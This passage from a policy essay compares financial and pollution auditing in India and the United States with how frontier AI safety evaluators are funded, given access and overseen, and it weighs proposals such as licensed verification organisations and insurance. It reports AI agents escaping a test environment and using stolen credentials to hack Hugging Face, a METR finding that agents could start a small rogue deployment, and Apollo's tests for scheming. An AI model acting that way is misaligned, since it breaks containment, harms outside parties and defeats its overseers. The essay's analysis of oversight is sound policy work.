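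Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the extra cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300. The experiment lasted only two years, and with more time, auditors and the colleges that checked them might have learned to collude.

### Which part of the package worked?

The experiment can't fully separate the effects of the package's parts, because every treated plant received all of them. Separating them would have required a group for each part, such as one with only random assignment and another with only repeat tests. With 473 plants, each group would have been too small to give a clear result.

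Some parts might also have little effect alone. If a central pool paid the fee but plants still chose their auditors, a lenient auditor would still get more work. If plants could not choose but nobody repeated the tests, an auditor could take the 45,000 rupees and invent the readings without visiting the plant. An auditor could also accept a bribe from the plant, although a real risk of discovery would lead the auditor to demand a larger one.

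The bonuses for accuracy began only in the second year, when reported pollution at treated plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. This suggests the bonuses helped, but the researchers did not randomise their timing, so something else might have changed that season. Auditors who had recently had a reading repeated also seemed to become more accurate at untreated plants, perhaps because they now expected checks there too.

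In the first year, the researchers had announced no bonus or penalty for accuracy, yet auditors reported higher pollution at treated plants from the start. They may have feared losing their certificates or their place in the scheme. But the law had always provided for punishment, and this had achieved little while plants chose their auditors and nobody repeated the auditors' tests.

### Evidence from American inspections

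Researchers can't measure a company's true profit directly, so studies of the PCAOB rely on indirect signs of a good audit. Some governments kept American inspectors out, which allowed Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, to compare foreign companies listed in the United States whose auditors the PCAOB could inspect with similar companies whose auditors it could not. Auditors the PCAOB could inspect warned more often that a client might fail and reported serious weaknesses in clients' controls more often. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings.

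DeFond and Lennox (2017), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, followed audit firms over time. When inspectors found more faults in a firm's audits of internal controls, the firm later issued more adverse opinions on clients' controls. It did so for clients whose accounts were misstated, which suggests better judgement and not just more caution. Audit fees also rose, so clients seem to have paid for some of the extra work.

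*Auditing the auditors* (Lennox and Pittman, 2010), however, found that companies did not appear to use the PCAOB's inspection reports to judge audit quality when choosing an auditor. One likely reason is that the PCAOB keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls private if the firm addresses them within a year. The study casts doubt on whether clients will punish a firm for a bad report, and some may even prefer a less demanding auditor. Inspections may still improve audits by prompting firms to correct mistakes.

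These findings support inspection more than fines and bans, since in each case the pressure came from inspectors reading files. They are weaker evidence than the Gujarat results because extra warnings are an improvement only if the companies deserved them, and researchers in the three studies could not check an auditor's opinion against a fresh measurement.

### Changing the incentive or punishing afterwards

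Ten more years with the client are worth 4 crore rupees in fees to the pump-maker's auditor. Suppose the penalty for a false opinion is the maximum fine of 4 crore plus a two-year ban that would cost the firm 24 crore from its 30 clients, for a total of 28 crore. If the firm thinks it has a 5% chance of being caught, the expected penalty is 1.4 crore, which is less than the fees it would keep by giving in to the managers. At 20%, the share of readings that the colleges repeated in Gujarat, the expected penalty rises to 5.6 crore, and the firm is better off financially giving an honest opinion.

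The 5% is invented, but the true figure may well be low. If the NFRA covers 4,000 audits a year, 23 orders are fewer than one for every 170 audits. Auditors who sign false accounts face a higher risk than this average, particularly if the company collapses. But the penalty comes about five years later, and the NFRA sometimes does not ban the audit firm, as in the Reliance Capital case. Raising the chance of detection would probably deter auditors more than raising the maximum fine.

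Changing who appoints and pays the auditor reduces what the auditor stands to lose by being honest. If the managers can't dismiss the auditor, the 4 crore is no longer at risk, and even a small chance of a small penalty makes honesty the better choice. The Gujarat results are consistent with this reasoning but can't prove it, because the same reforms also introduced repeat tests.

A large company would be harder to reform than a textile plant. An auditor may need months to learn how a bank values its loans, so randomly choosing a new auditor every year would waste much of that effort. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning financial auditors for longer periods. Someone also has to assign the auditors and run the pool, and in India that would probably give more power to the government, which owns some of the largest companies.

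Repeat testing might be easier to introduce. At present an NFRA inspector mainly reads the auditor's file, which can reveal missing work but not a well-made false record. In the nearest equivalent to the Gujarat tests, a second auditor would choose twenty of the March invoices and check them against the delivery notes and with the customers. This would cost far less than a second audit, and it would catch an auditor who had invented the first set of checks. The NFRA might need wider powers to do this routinely, because section 132 lets it demand a company's own records when investigating misconduct, but not for ordinary inspections.

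## Who audits frontier AI safety today, and who checks their work?

No public body seems to have the job of inspecting AI auditors, and none can bar an auditor from the work. Developers have mostly decided for themselves whether to let an auditor in. Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in October 2024 and later co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, said of developers, "They kind of write their own rules" (Fortune, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, 2026). The developers' own association, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), described outside assessment as something to use "where appropriate".

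In the first arrangements with outsiders, METR tested GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements. It had no right to tell anyone else what it found, and there was no formal expectation that the results would affect a release. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR asked people not to call this work an audit.

Access then improved, though accounts differ on how much. OpenAI said in a Future of Life Institute survey (2025) that outside testers had received early versions of o3 as well as the final release candidates, and OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* dates the practice back to GPT-4. Apollo Research, one of those testers, writes in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders often saw only the final version, shortly before release.

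Testing a finished model can be too late. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a large group of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen login details to hack Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The agents wanted information for a task (Chan 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). Apollo argues that no test of a finished model could have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The argument is sound, though Apollo has an interest in it because it offers to do the earlier testing.

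Two months later, several developers promised to let outsiders, known as embedded evaluators, work inside their companies with roughly the access of an employee. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomes the promise but warns that it may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or if developers ignore their findings.

### METR

Donors pay for most of METR's work. METR lists foundations, individuals and the UK's AI Security Institute among its supporters, and it earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it now refuses donations from people who work at frontier developers. In an older post in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, its founder, Barnes, described a looser rule that excluded only donations from senior decision-makers. Developers do give METR free tokens, the units in which they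 bill for the use of their models. METR calls the amount significant, so a developer that stopped providing them could make METR's research a good deal more expensive.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* gives the most detailed account of the terms a developer will accept. METR asked whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. Each company let METR use its most capable internal model, read the model's raw reasoning, and see confidential information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but lacked the means to make it highly robust.

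The companies could not veto the report, although METR had needed their approval for some earlier ones. Each company could still remove or anonymise its own confidential information, and could leave the pilot without the public knowing at any point before it approved the information METR wanted to publish. If five developers joined such an exercise and the one with the worst results withdrew, readers would get a report on four companies that looked complete. There is no sign that this happened in 2026, but the terms would have kept such a withdrawal from the public.

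METR told readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. It also admitted that its need for good relations with the companies had affected some decisions, such as offering a silent exit and being reluctant to contest redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that it couldn't solidly defend and that mattered little to the assessment. A careful auditor would do that anyway, but the redactions are more worrying because readers can't judge what METR allowed to be removed. METR stands by its conclusions, and few auditors are this open about the pressure they work under.

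A later arrangement with Anthropic goes further. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team was getting employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes six people working in Anthropic's offices on the company's equipment, and reports that Anthropic can still require METR to remove certain sensitive findings. Anthropic says some of the information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. That justifies some redactions, but the audited company still decides which ones.

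METR also restricts what its own staff know. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) sets out six levels of secrecy. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they discuss it by codename. Developers would probably share much less without such rules, but the rules also leave few colleagues able to spot a mistake.

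### Apollo Research

Apollo Research tests models mainly for scheming, which means covertly working against their developers in pursuit of unintended goals. Under its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it generally charges the organisations it works for the market rate. It refuses fees that depend on the result, and staff with a financial interest in a developer stay out of that developer's evaluation.

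So Apollo, like the pump-maker's auditor, can lose a client over an unwelcome report, and its ban on result-based fees doesn't change that.

Apollo could also sell software to the developers it evaluates. In January Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was leaving its non-profit sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose that can take money from investors. A separate team is building tools that monitor AI agents, and its first target customers are companies at the frontier of developing or using such agents. India's pending Bill would forbid the auditors of some companies to combine auditing with such sales. Apollo's published norms exclude grants and investments from organisations it evaluates but don't cover product sales, though they summarise only part of its internal policy, which may be stricter.

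As a safeguard, Apollo reserves one of its three board seats for a "mission director" who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. The other two directors can presumably outvote him.

In November Apollo agreed to place six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will study whether training encourages models to subvert human control, whether tests can elicit this behaviour, whether it occurs when OpenAI uses its models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. If the team divides its time evenly, each question gets six person-months, which is not a lot for a company that trains models all year. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the access as "scoped", meaning that the two sides have agreed to limit it. In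 return, Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work. This right could be very useful. If OpenAI won't show the team certain training records, Apollo should be able to tell readers so, even though it can't describe them.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors that month, including Apollo and METR. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the agreements but noted that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised employee-level access in September. Apollo's use of the word "scoped" suggests that Mowshowitz is right that the agreements provide less access than Altman promised.

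### Government institutes and commercial firms

Taxpayers fund the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), so it needs neither fees nor donations. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes one of the largest safety evaluation teams in the world, which the institute has been building since November 2023. In 2025 the team was testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse every week, using tools that OpenAI doesn't release to the public, according to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025). The institute has published results from its tests of several models and the software framework it uses to run evaluations, which helps outsiders repeat its methods.

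OpenAI's agreements with the institute and with its American counterpart are voluntary. Publicly funded evaluators don't depend on fees from the companies they evaluate, but even they have needed an invitation. A government may also have reason to be tactful with these companies if it hopes they will invest in the country.

Commercial firms are now starting to do this work too. OpenAI's four assessors include Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Anthropic is working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face. Accounting firms have shown some interest, as PwC did in its comments to the NTIA, but none are on Anthropic's list. The bodies that discipline accountants therefore have little authority over the people who assess AI safety.

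Accenture can supply far more staff than METR or Apollo, but it has a commercial interest in Anthropic's success. In December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group to bring Claude to large companies. Anthropic's stated criteria require evaluators to hold no equity in the developer and not to depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is too big to depend on Anthropic in the ordinary sense. A small evaluator with one large client is more likely to fail a test of dependence than a large firm that profits from other business with the developer.

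### What the rules require

On 29 September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company agreed to do:

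- by 31 December 2026, form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls;
- by 31 January 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The auditors have no set date to finish. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that calls the accord "nonbinding". A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty, according to Faisal's *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (2026).

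This schedule sets no qualifications for the auditor, no rules on independence and no penalty for a bad audit. Anthropic describes the original pledge as one to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators", and has written its own criteria for whether its auditors count as independent. OpenAI presents its November agreements as fulfilling the accord, which Mowshowitz finds plausible. If that is right, a few short pilots may be enough to fulfil it.

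The order of the deadlines creates another risk. Companies must hire an auditor a month before their internal standards are due, and a company in a hurry may well ask the new auditor to help write them. The auditor would then be checking the company against standards the auditor helped write. The NFRA accused Reliance Capital's auditors of similar self-review.

European law is stricter, but its requirements fall mostly on developers. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to have them evaluated, but lets developers do the evaluations themselves. A voluntary code of practice also requires its signatories to appoint independent external evaluators who are "adequately qualified". A signatory can do without them if its model is similarly safe to one already assessed, or if it searched early and found nobody suitable.

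The Act is stricter about the evaluators the European Commission can appoint under Article 92, who must have relevant expertise and be independent of any AI provider. This is the closest any of these regimes comes to a qualification rule, and it covers only people working for the regulator. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act provides no comparable fine for an outside evaluator who reports a false result.

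California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers their use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer can apparently comply by disclosing that it used none. New York's similar RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The fines in both laws are for developers. Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor, so neither specifies who may do the job or what happens to someone who does it badly.

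These laws still need competent auditors, because a regulator has to find out whether a developer's safety claims are true. Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that evaluators might soon be unable to verify claims about loss of control without deeper access, and that this could undermine both the European and state laws.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out, and gave no further details.

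The researchers give a different account. Korbak wrote that the reason he was given for his firing was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he never learned more than that about the reason. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI. In their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers say he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

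Both accounts could be partly true. OpenAI may have had a reasonable rule about what staff could tell METR, and Korbak may have broken it while trying to help the investigation. Outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were fair without seeing the rule and the messages. The firings did not block METR's report on the break-in, which METR had published in late August. OpenAI also chose METR as one of its assessors in November, which is some evidence that it did not want to be rid of METR altogether.

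The firings could still make the next investigation harder, even if they were fully justified. An engineer who gets a question from METR now knows that a colleague lost his job after talking to METR, and that the company hasn't publicly explained what he did wrong. The safe course is to answer briefly or pass the question to a lawyer. The three researchers feared this kind of chilling effect and urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside monitors in.

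A sales manager at an Indian pump-maker who explains invoices to the company's auditor is doing what company law expects, but METR has only the rights OpenAI agreed to give it. METR and OpenAI could easily reduce uncertainty about what staff may tell METR by agreeing in writing, before an investigation starts, which employees may speak freely and who decides in doubtful cases.

The law could give outsiders a right of access to AI systems even though developers worry about secrecy. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee, points out in AI Now Institute's *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* that outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also guard their intellectual property.

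### Who would catch a bad audit?

If an evaluator reports 500 trials of an unreleased model after running only 50, the developer could probably tell from its usage records, but it has little reason to complain if the report is flattering. To check the count, a rival evaluator would need access to the same version of the model, which the developer may have replaced by then. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said repeatable tests matter alongside access, and this case shows why. Someone inside the evaluator might speak up, but secrecy like METR's leaves few people who know enough to do so.

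Even after the truth came out, the consequences would depend on who chose to act. The developer could end the contract or sue, and donors or investors could withdraw their money. But the evaluator could start work for another developer the following month, because nobody keeps a register of evaluators that it could be removed from.

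## What systems have been proposed for licensing or overseeing AI auditors?

Suppose a developer wants an outside opinion on whether its new model can break into well-defended computers, and asks two evaluators for proposals. One wants three months, 500 trials and every software tool a real attacker would use. The other offers to finish in two weeks without the tools. The developer hires the second, which finds nothing alarming and reports that. The developer has shopped for a lenient auditor without anyone lying.

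Brundage and colleagues call this "opinion shopping" and expect it wherever audit standards are too flexible. At least five designs would make opinion shopping harder or let someone punish an auditor for bad work. All are still proposals, except for a voluntary pilot in Connecticut.

### An auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create a non-profit body modelled on the PCAOB. It would accredit AI auditors, inspect their work, and fine them or withdraw their accreditation for serious violations. The government would approve its standards, but the body would be outside the civil service so that it could pay enough to attract experts.

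An "audit" can mean two weeks of tests or several years of monitoring, so each audit would be labeled with one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Cost estimates are very rough.

- AAL-1 takes a few weeks to a few months and costs perhaps $300,000 to $600,000. The auditor tests one system from the outside, sees a little internal information, and otherwise takes the company's word. It can find dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, but not anything the company hides.
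- AAL-2 takes months and costs $1 million or more. The auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests, interviews staff in several departments, and checks that the model it tested is the one customers get. This can expose sloppy work and hand-picked results, though a secret training run would probably escape it.
- AAL-3 lasts for years. The auditor has full access to the models and can examine anything, which should catch most concealment. Someone other than the audited company must pay.
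- AAL-4 is for cases in which the company may be trying hard to cheat. Several independent teams would make unannounced inspections and rely on tamper-evident computer records. Brundage and colleagues think a safety agreement between the United States and China might need this. Either of the top two levels could cost several million dollars a year.

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-year. Apollo's four-month placement at OpenAI is long enough for AAL-2, but Apollo's access may be too limited.

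The levels would make some shopping for weaker audits visible. The developer that bought the two-week test would have to publish it as AAL-1, and a customer could ask why it hadn't paid for AAL-2. But the developer could still pick the more lenient of two auditors offering the same level. To catch that auditor, the oversight body might have someone else repeat the audit with equivalent access. It could also measure how often different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence.

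People from METR and Apollo, which the new body would oversee, helped write the proposal, though contributors did not have to endorse all of it. Fortune reports that AVERI, the institute Brundage founded, takes donations from current and former non-executive employees of frontier developers. METR refuses money from people who work at those companies, and an official overseer would probably need a rule at least that strict.

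A weakness of this design is that developers would still choose and pay their auditors at the lower levels. Pollution auditors in Gujarat filed false readings even though the regulator there could withdraw their certificates too. Brundage and colleagues could reply that Gujarat's old system had no routine repeat tests, whereas their body would check audits. They also want standard contracts that leave less room for shopping around, and progress by the end of 2026 towards other ways of paying auditors. But they require outside money only from AAL-3 upwards, and only AAL-1 and AAL-2 audits are realistic in the near term.

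### Licences for private verifiers

*Regulatory Markets*, by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes a larger role for private bodies. The government would set the required outcomes and license private regulators, and AI developers would have to pay one of them for oversight. The government might require, for example, that a model not help a novice make a biological weapon. The licensed regulators would then compete to find the best way to check this.

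Supporters of a market in private oversight argue that officials understand frontier models less well than developers do, and that any testing method written into law would soon be out of date. Dean Ball, a policy writer, has proposed a voluntary version in which developers who accept private oversight gain some protection from lawsuits. Fathom, a non-profit that also helps fund AVERI, turned Ball's idea into model legislation and campaigns for it. Fathom calls the licensed bodies independent verification organisations (IVOs).

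In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which included IVOs and left licensing to the government's existing testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The bill that succeeded it in July, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), gives the job to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

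Only the largest developers would have to hire an IVO: those with revenue above $5 billion over the previous three years and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development. An organisation that wanted a licence would submit a plan covering:

- its tests and how it would keep them up to date;
- how it would prescribe fixes and check that the developer had made them;
- the qualifications of its staff and any subcontractors.

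The Under Secretary could grant the licence only after finding that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan was adequate.

The test for "adequate" is unusual because an independent verification organization (IVO) has to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk roughly means the risk that the model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to $1 billion of damage, in one incident. Two IVOs could run the same tests, get the same numbers, and still disagree about whether faster drug discovery justifies a 1 in 10,000 chance of such an incident.

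The bill leaves most conflict rules to regulations, due within 180 days. The regulations must require IVOs to report their sources of funding and revenue and to audit their own staff and leaders for independence. The person in charge of each assessment would sign a statement that the IVO had no conflicts of interest. The Under Secretary's rules would determine whether METR could accept free tokens or Apollo could sell monitoring software to developers.

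The reporting duties are much stricter than the terms METR has accepted. An IVO would report to the government and the developer simultaneously, at least every six months. It would also have to report within seven days of learning that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, and tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could then suspend the model. The developer would have to open its records, staff and systems to the IVO, publish a redacted copy of each report, and explain the redactions. METR's pilot allowed developers to leave quietly after a bad result, which they could not do under this proposal.

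### How an IVO could lose its licence

The Under Secretary would have to revoke a licence on finding that:

- the IVO's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate;
- the IVO has departed from the plan in a way that seriously weakens its work;
- a change has compromised its independence from the AI industry;
- models it verified did not have their risks under acceptable control, unless the IVO had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make;
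- new technology has made its methods obsolete;
- it has not met its duties under the bill's section on verification.

An IVO could therefore lose its licence because a model turned out to be too dangerous, even if the IVO had checked it properly. In financial auditing, by contrast, missing a fraud is not in itself misconduct.

The bill is lenient in other ways. It forbids an IVO to knowingly misrepresent anything important in a report, but only developers face that section's fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. After a catastrophe, victims could sue the IVO only over death or serious injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. This would protect small evaluators from claims they couldn't pay, but it would also leave a careless one with little to lose except its licence and reputation. If only two or three IVOs were in business, the government might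 hesitate to close one because developers would have few others to hire.

A second kind of auditor would not need a licence, so the Under Secretary could not respond to bad work by revoking one. Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years would hire such an auditor each year to check that they followed their own safety framework. Neither the developer nor the auditor could hold a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the result.

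### Would developers pick the lenient IVO?

The developer would choose its IVO and presumably pay it. The Institute for Law and AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* calls this a key design flaw of IVO proposals generally, because the IVO would have the same conflict of interest as the pump-maker's auditor. Tech Policy Press makes a similar point about existing evaluators, many of which are so small that they could easily come to depend on the companies they assess.

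The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank with which Ball is affiliated, answers that IVOs will compete on their records. It says no developer wants an IVO that charges more or has a reputation for being "slow or incompetent", and that an IVO doing shoddy work could lose its licence. The point about reputation is weak, because a developer that prefers fast, cheap audits will hire the evaluator that offered to finish in two weeks. The threat of losing the licence is a better answer, provided the government finds out about the bad work.

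Under the bill, a developer could not hide a critical report from the government by commissioning a more favorable one, because the government would already have the first. The Under Secretary could also order a new assessment to check whether it reproduced the earlier findings. However, the bill would not stop a developer from replacing a strict IVO when its contract ended. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, by Fathom, the main campaigner for IVOs, concedes that a competitive market fits voluntary verification more naturally than compulsory verification.

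Accountants also complain that the bill does not require "contemporaneous records", meaning records made during the work (Germer, 2026, *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*). The bill partly addresses this by requiring IVOs to keep the materials behind each report for five years. It does not specify when they must make those records, but the Under Secretary could easily do so in the regulations.

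Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the FRONTIER Act, which went to committee on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Fathom endorsed it. OpenAI supports parts of it, including compulsory outside audits (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). The bill was still in committee in early September. Later that month, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. If the FRONTIER Act doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

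Some states have acted sooner. Connecticut's pilot lets its consumer protection department approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs), whose certificates would help a company in court without fully protecting it. Virginia has ordered a study of the IVO model. A California bill that Fathom supported would have shielded certified developers from liability, but it failed this year. The FRONTIER Act would block new state requirements on outside audits of catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The act targets laws like California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, so a weak federal system could replace stronger state ones.

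### One tester that the industry pays for

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposed a single standards body to test all frontier models. With only one tester, developers couldn't shop around. Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, one of the companies the body would test. The industry would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent experts and people from the open-source community.

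Under Hassabis's proposal, developers would at first voluntarily submit their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body would update its tests perhaps every three months and eventually write its own in secret, so that developers could not train their models to pass. Outside auditors would help with the testing, but Hassabis doesn't explain who would license or punish them.

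The model for this is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices American stockbrokers. Brokerages fund it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. *A FINRA for AI* (Kahn, 2026) lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among the plan's supporters. David Sacks, who generally opposes regulating technology, preferred it to direct government control. Kahn also cites a Bloomberg report that the White House was considering a version of it. Hassabis wanted the proposed body running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), but it does not seem to have opened by early December.

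Critics' strongest evidence is FINRA's own record. FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", but it labelled none in the first year, according to SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises firms in securities lawsuits. SLCG thought at least 13 brokerages deserved the label. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, has said that its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them than to comply.

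Supporters can answer that a government regulator oversees FINRA and that public members outnumber industry members on its board. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy doubt that this is enough, because public members can also have conflicts of interest and the board's priorities can drift. They compare the plan to credit rating agencies, which took fees from the companies whose debt they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis.

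The comparison is a little unfair, because a company could switch rating agencies, while Hassabis proposes only one tester. The main danger is that the industry has so few members. If six developers paid equal shares of the budget, any one of them could threaten to leave while the scheme was voluntary and take a sixth of the money with it. Nguyen and colleagues suggest contracts that tie several years of funding to access, so that a developer could not quietly withdraw. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants a clear timetable for making the scheme compulsory and independent audits of whether companies meet its standards.

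### Letting an insurer choose

The Institute for Law and AI would make developers buy liability insurance, so that an insurer with its own money at stake would assess the risk. Suppose the law requires $1 billion of cover. If the insurer puts the chance of a full claim at 1 in 200 a year, it needs $5 million a year to cover expected losses. If its inspector missed a flaw and the true chance is 1 in 20, the expected loss is $50 million a year, and the insurer bears the extra $45 million. It therefore has good reason to hire the evaluator that wants 500 trials.

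Insurers also want to reduce risk after selling a policy. In another article, the Institute for Law and AI gives the example of car insurers, which offer safety training and use devices that monitor driving.

CSIS, a Washington think tank, argues in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that insurers can't set a sensible price because they can't see which AI models their customers use or whether the promised safeguards exist. Insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers never developed the means to check customers' security well enough to improve it.

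The law could remove part of this problem by giving insurers a right to inspect. This would be easier to arrange for a handful of frontier developers than for the thousands of businesses that use their models. CSIS also recommends licensing IVOs, and a commentary in Fortune (2026) predicts that the FRONTIER Act would help an insurance market develop. Insurance and licensing would work well together if the insurer, rather than the developer, hired the licensed IVO.

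Even an insurer that inspects developers would have too little reason to prevent accidents that do far more harm than its policy covers. Suppose an accident would do $100 billion of harm and the policy pays at most $1 billion. A safeguard that cuts the yearly chance of the accident by 1 in 1,000 is worth $100 million a year to the public but only $1 million to the insurer. Insurers would probably be good at preventing accidents they could afford to pay for, but would do too little to prevent the worst ones. A developer might also choose a thinly funded insurer that would go bankrupt after a disaster, so someone would still have to regulate the insurers.

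### Neutral standards and government tests

Nguyen and colleagues would divide the jobs that Hassabis gives to one body. A standards board, barred from taking money from AI companies, would define "safe" and "tested". The companies would pay for shared testing tools so that different evaluators' results could be compared. Public-interest institutions would run the tests. Nguyen and colleagues suggest pairing RAND, a research organisation with long experience of classified work, with a civil rights group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

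Some tests are too dangerous to leave entirely to private firms. Testing whether a model can help build a biological weapon requires questions and correct answers, and the answers alone could help a terrorist. A successful test also produces information that a hostile government would want. Government scientists with security clearances and access to secret intelligence could run these tests. The Foundation for American Innovation wants strong government testing capacity alongside the IVOs. Nguyen and colleagues would limit the government's role, letting a small cleared group advise on the design of tests but not write them. The public would see a rating, the developer would see the findings, and only cleared officials would see the dangerous details.

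Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to go further and create a federal agency that could block model releases from the day it opens. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares the proposed agency to the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American aircraft.

Government testers need steady political support. CAISI's director resigned in July 2026 after about three months, and Kahn reports that the administration had already replaced its first choice because he had once worked for Anthropic. An agency that excludes people with experience at the leading companies will struggle to hire anyone who can test their models. Nguyen and colleagues propose paying for students' education in return for government service, and offering secure careers so that evaluators are less likely to leave for a developer. These measures would take years to produce senior staff. Spreading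 the less sensitive tests among several institutions would help sooner, because one resignation or budget cut could not stop all of them.

Secrecy would make a bad government test hard to catch, so a second team with security clearance, reporting to someone else, could repeat a random sample of the tests.

The table compares the designs as their supporters describe them. For IVOs it follows the FRONTIER Act.

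| Design | Who picks the auditor? | Who pays? | Who sets the standards? | Who can punish the auditor? | What happens if a developer shops for a lenient auditor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor of auditors | The developer, at least at AAL-1 and AAL-2 | Usually the developer; someone else from AAL-3 upwards | The oversight body, with government approval | The oversight body, by fines or loss of accreditation | Inspections may expose the auditor; the plan sets no penalty for the developer |
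| Licensed IVOs | The developer, from those with a licence | Presumably the developer | The Under Secretary sets minimum rules; each IVO proposes its methods | The Under Secretary, by revoking the licence | No penalty for shopping, but the government sees every report and can order another assessment |
| Industry-funded body | The body does the testing and would probably choose any outside help | Mostly the industry | The body | Unclear; it could presumably stop using an outside auditor | It has no rival tester to choose, but can stay out while the scheme is voluntary |
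| Compulsory insurance | The insurer | The developer, through its premiums | Mainly the insurer | The insurer, by ending the contract | It must find an insurer willing to risk its own money, or one too poor to pay |
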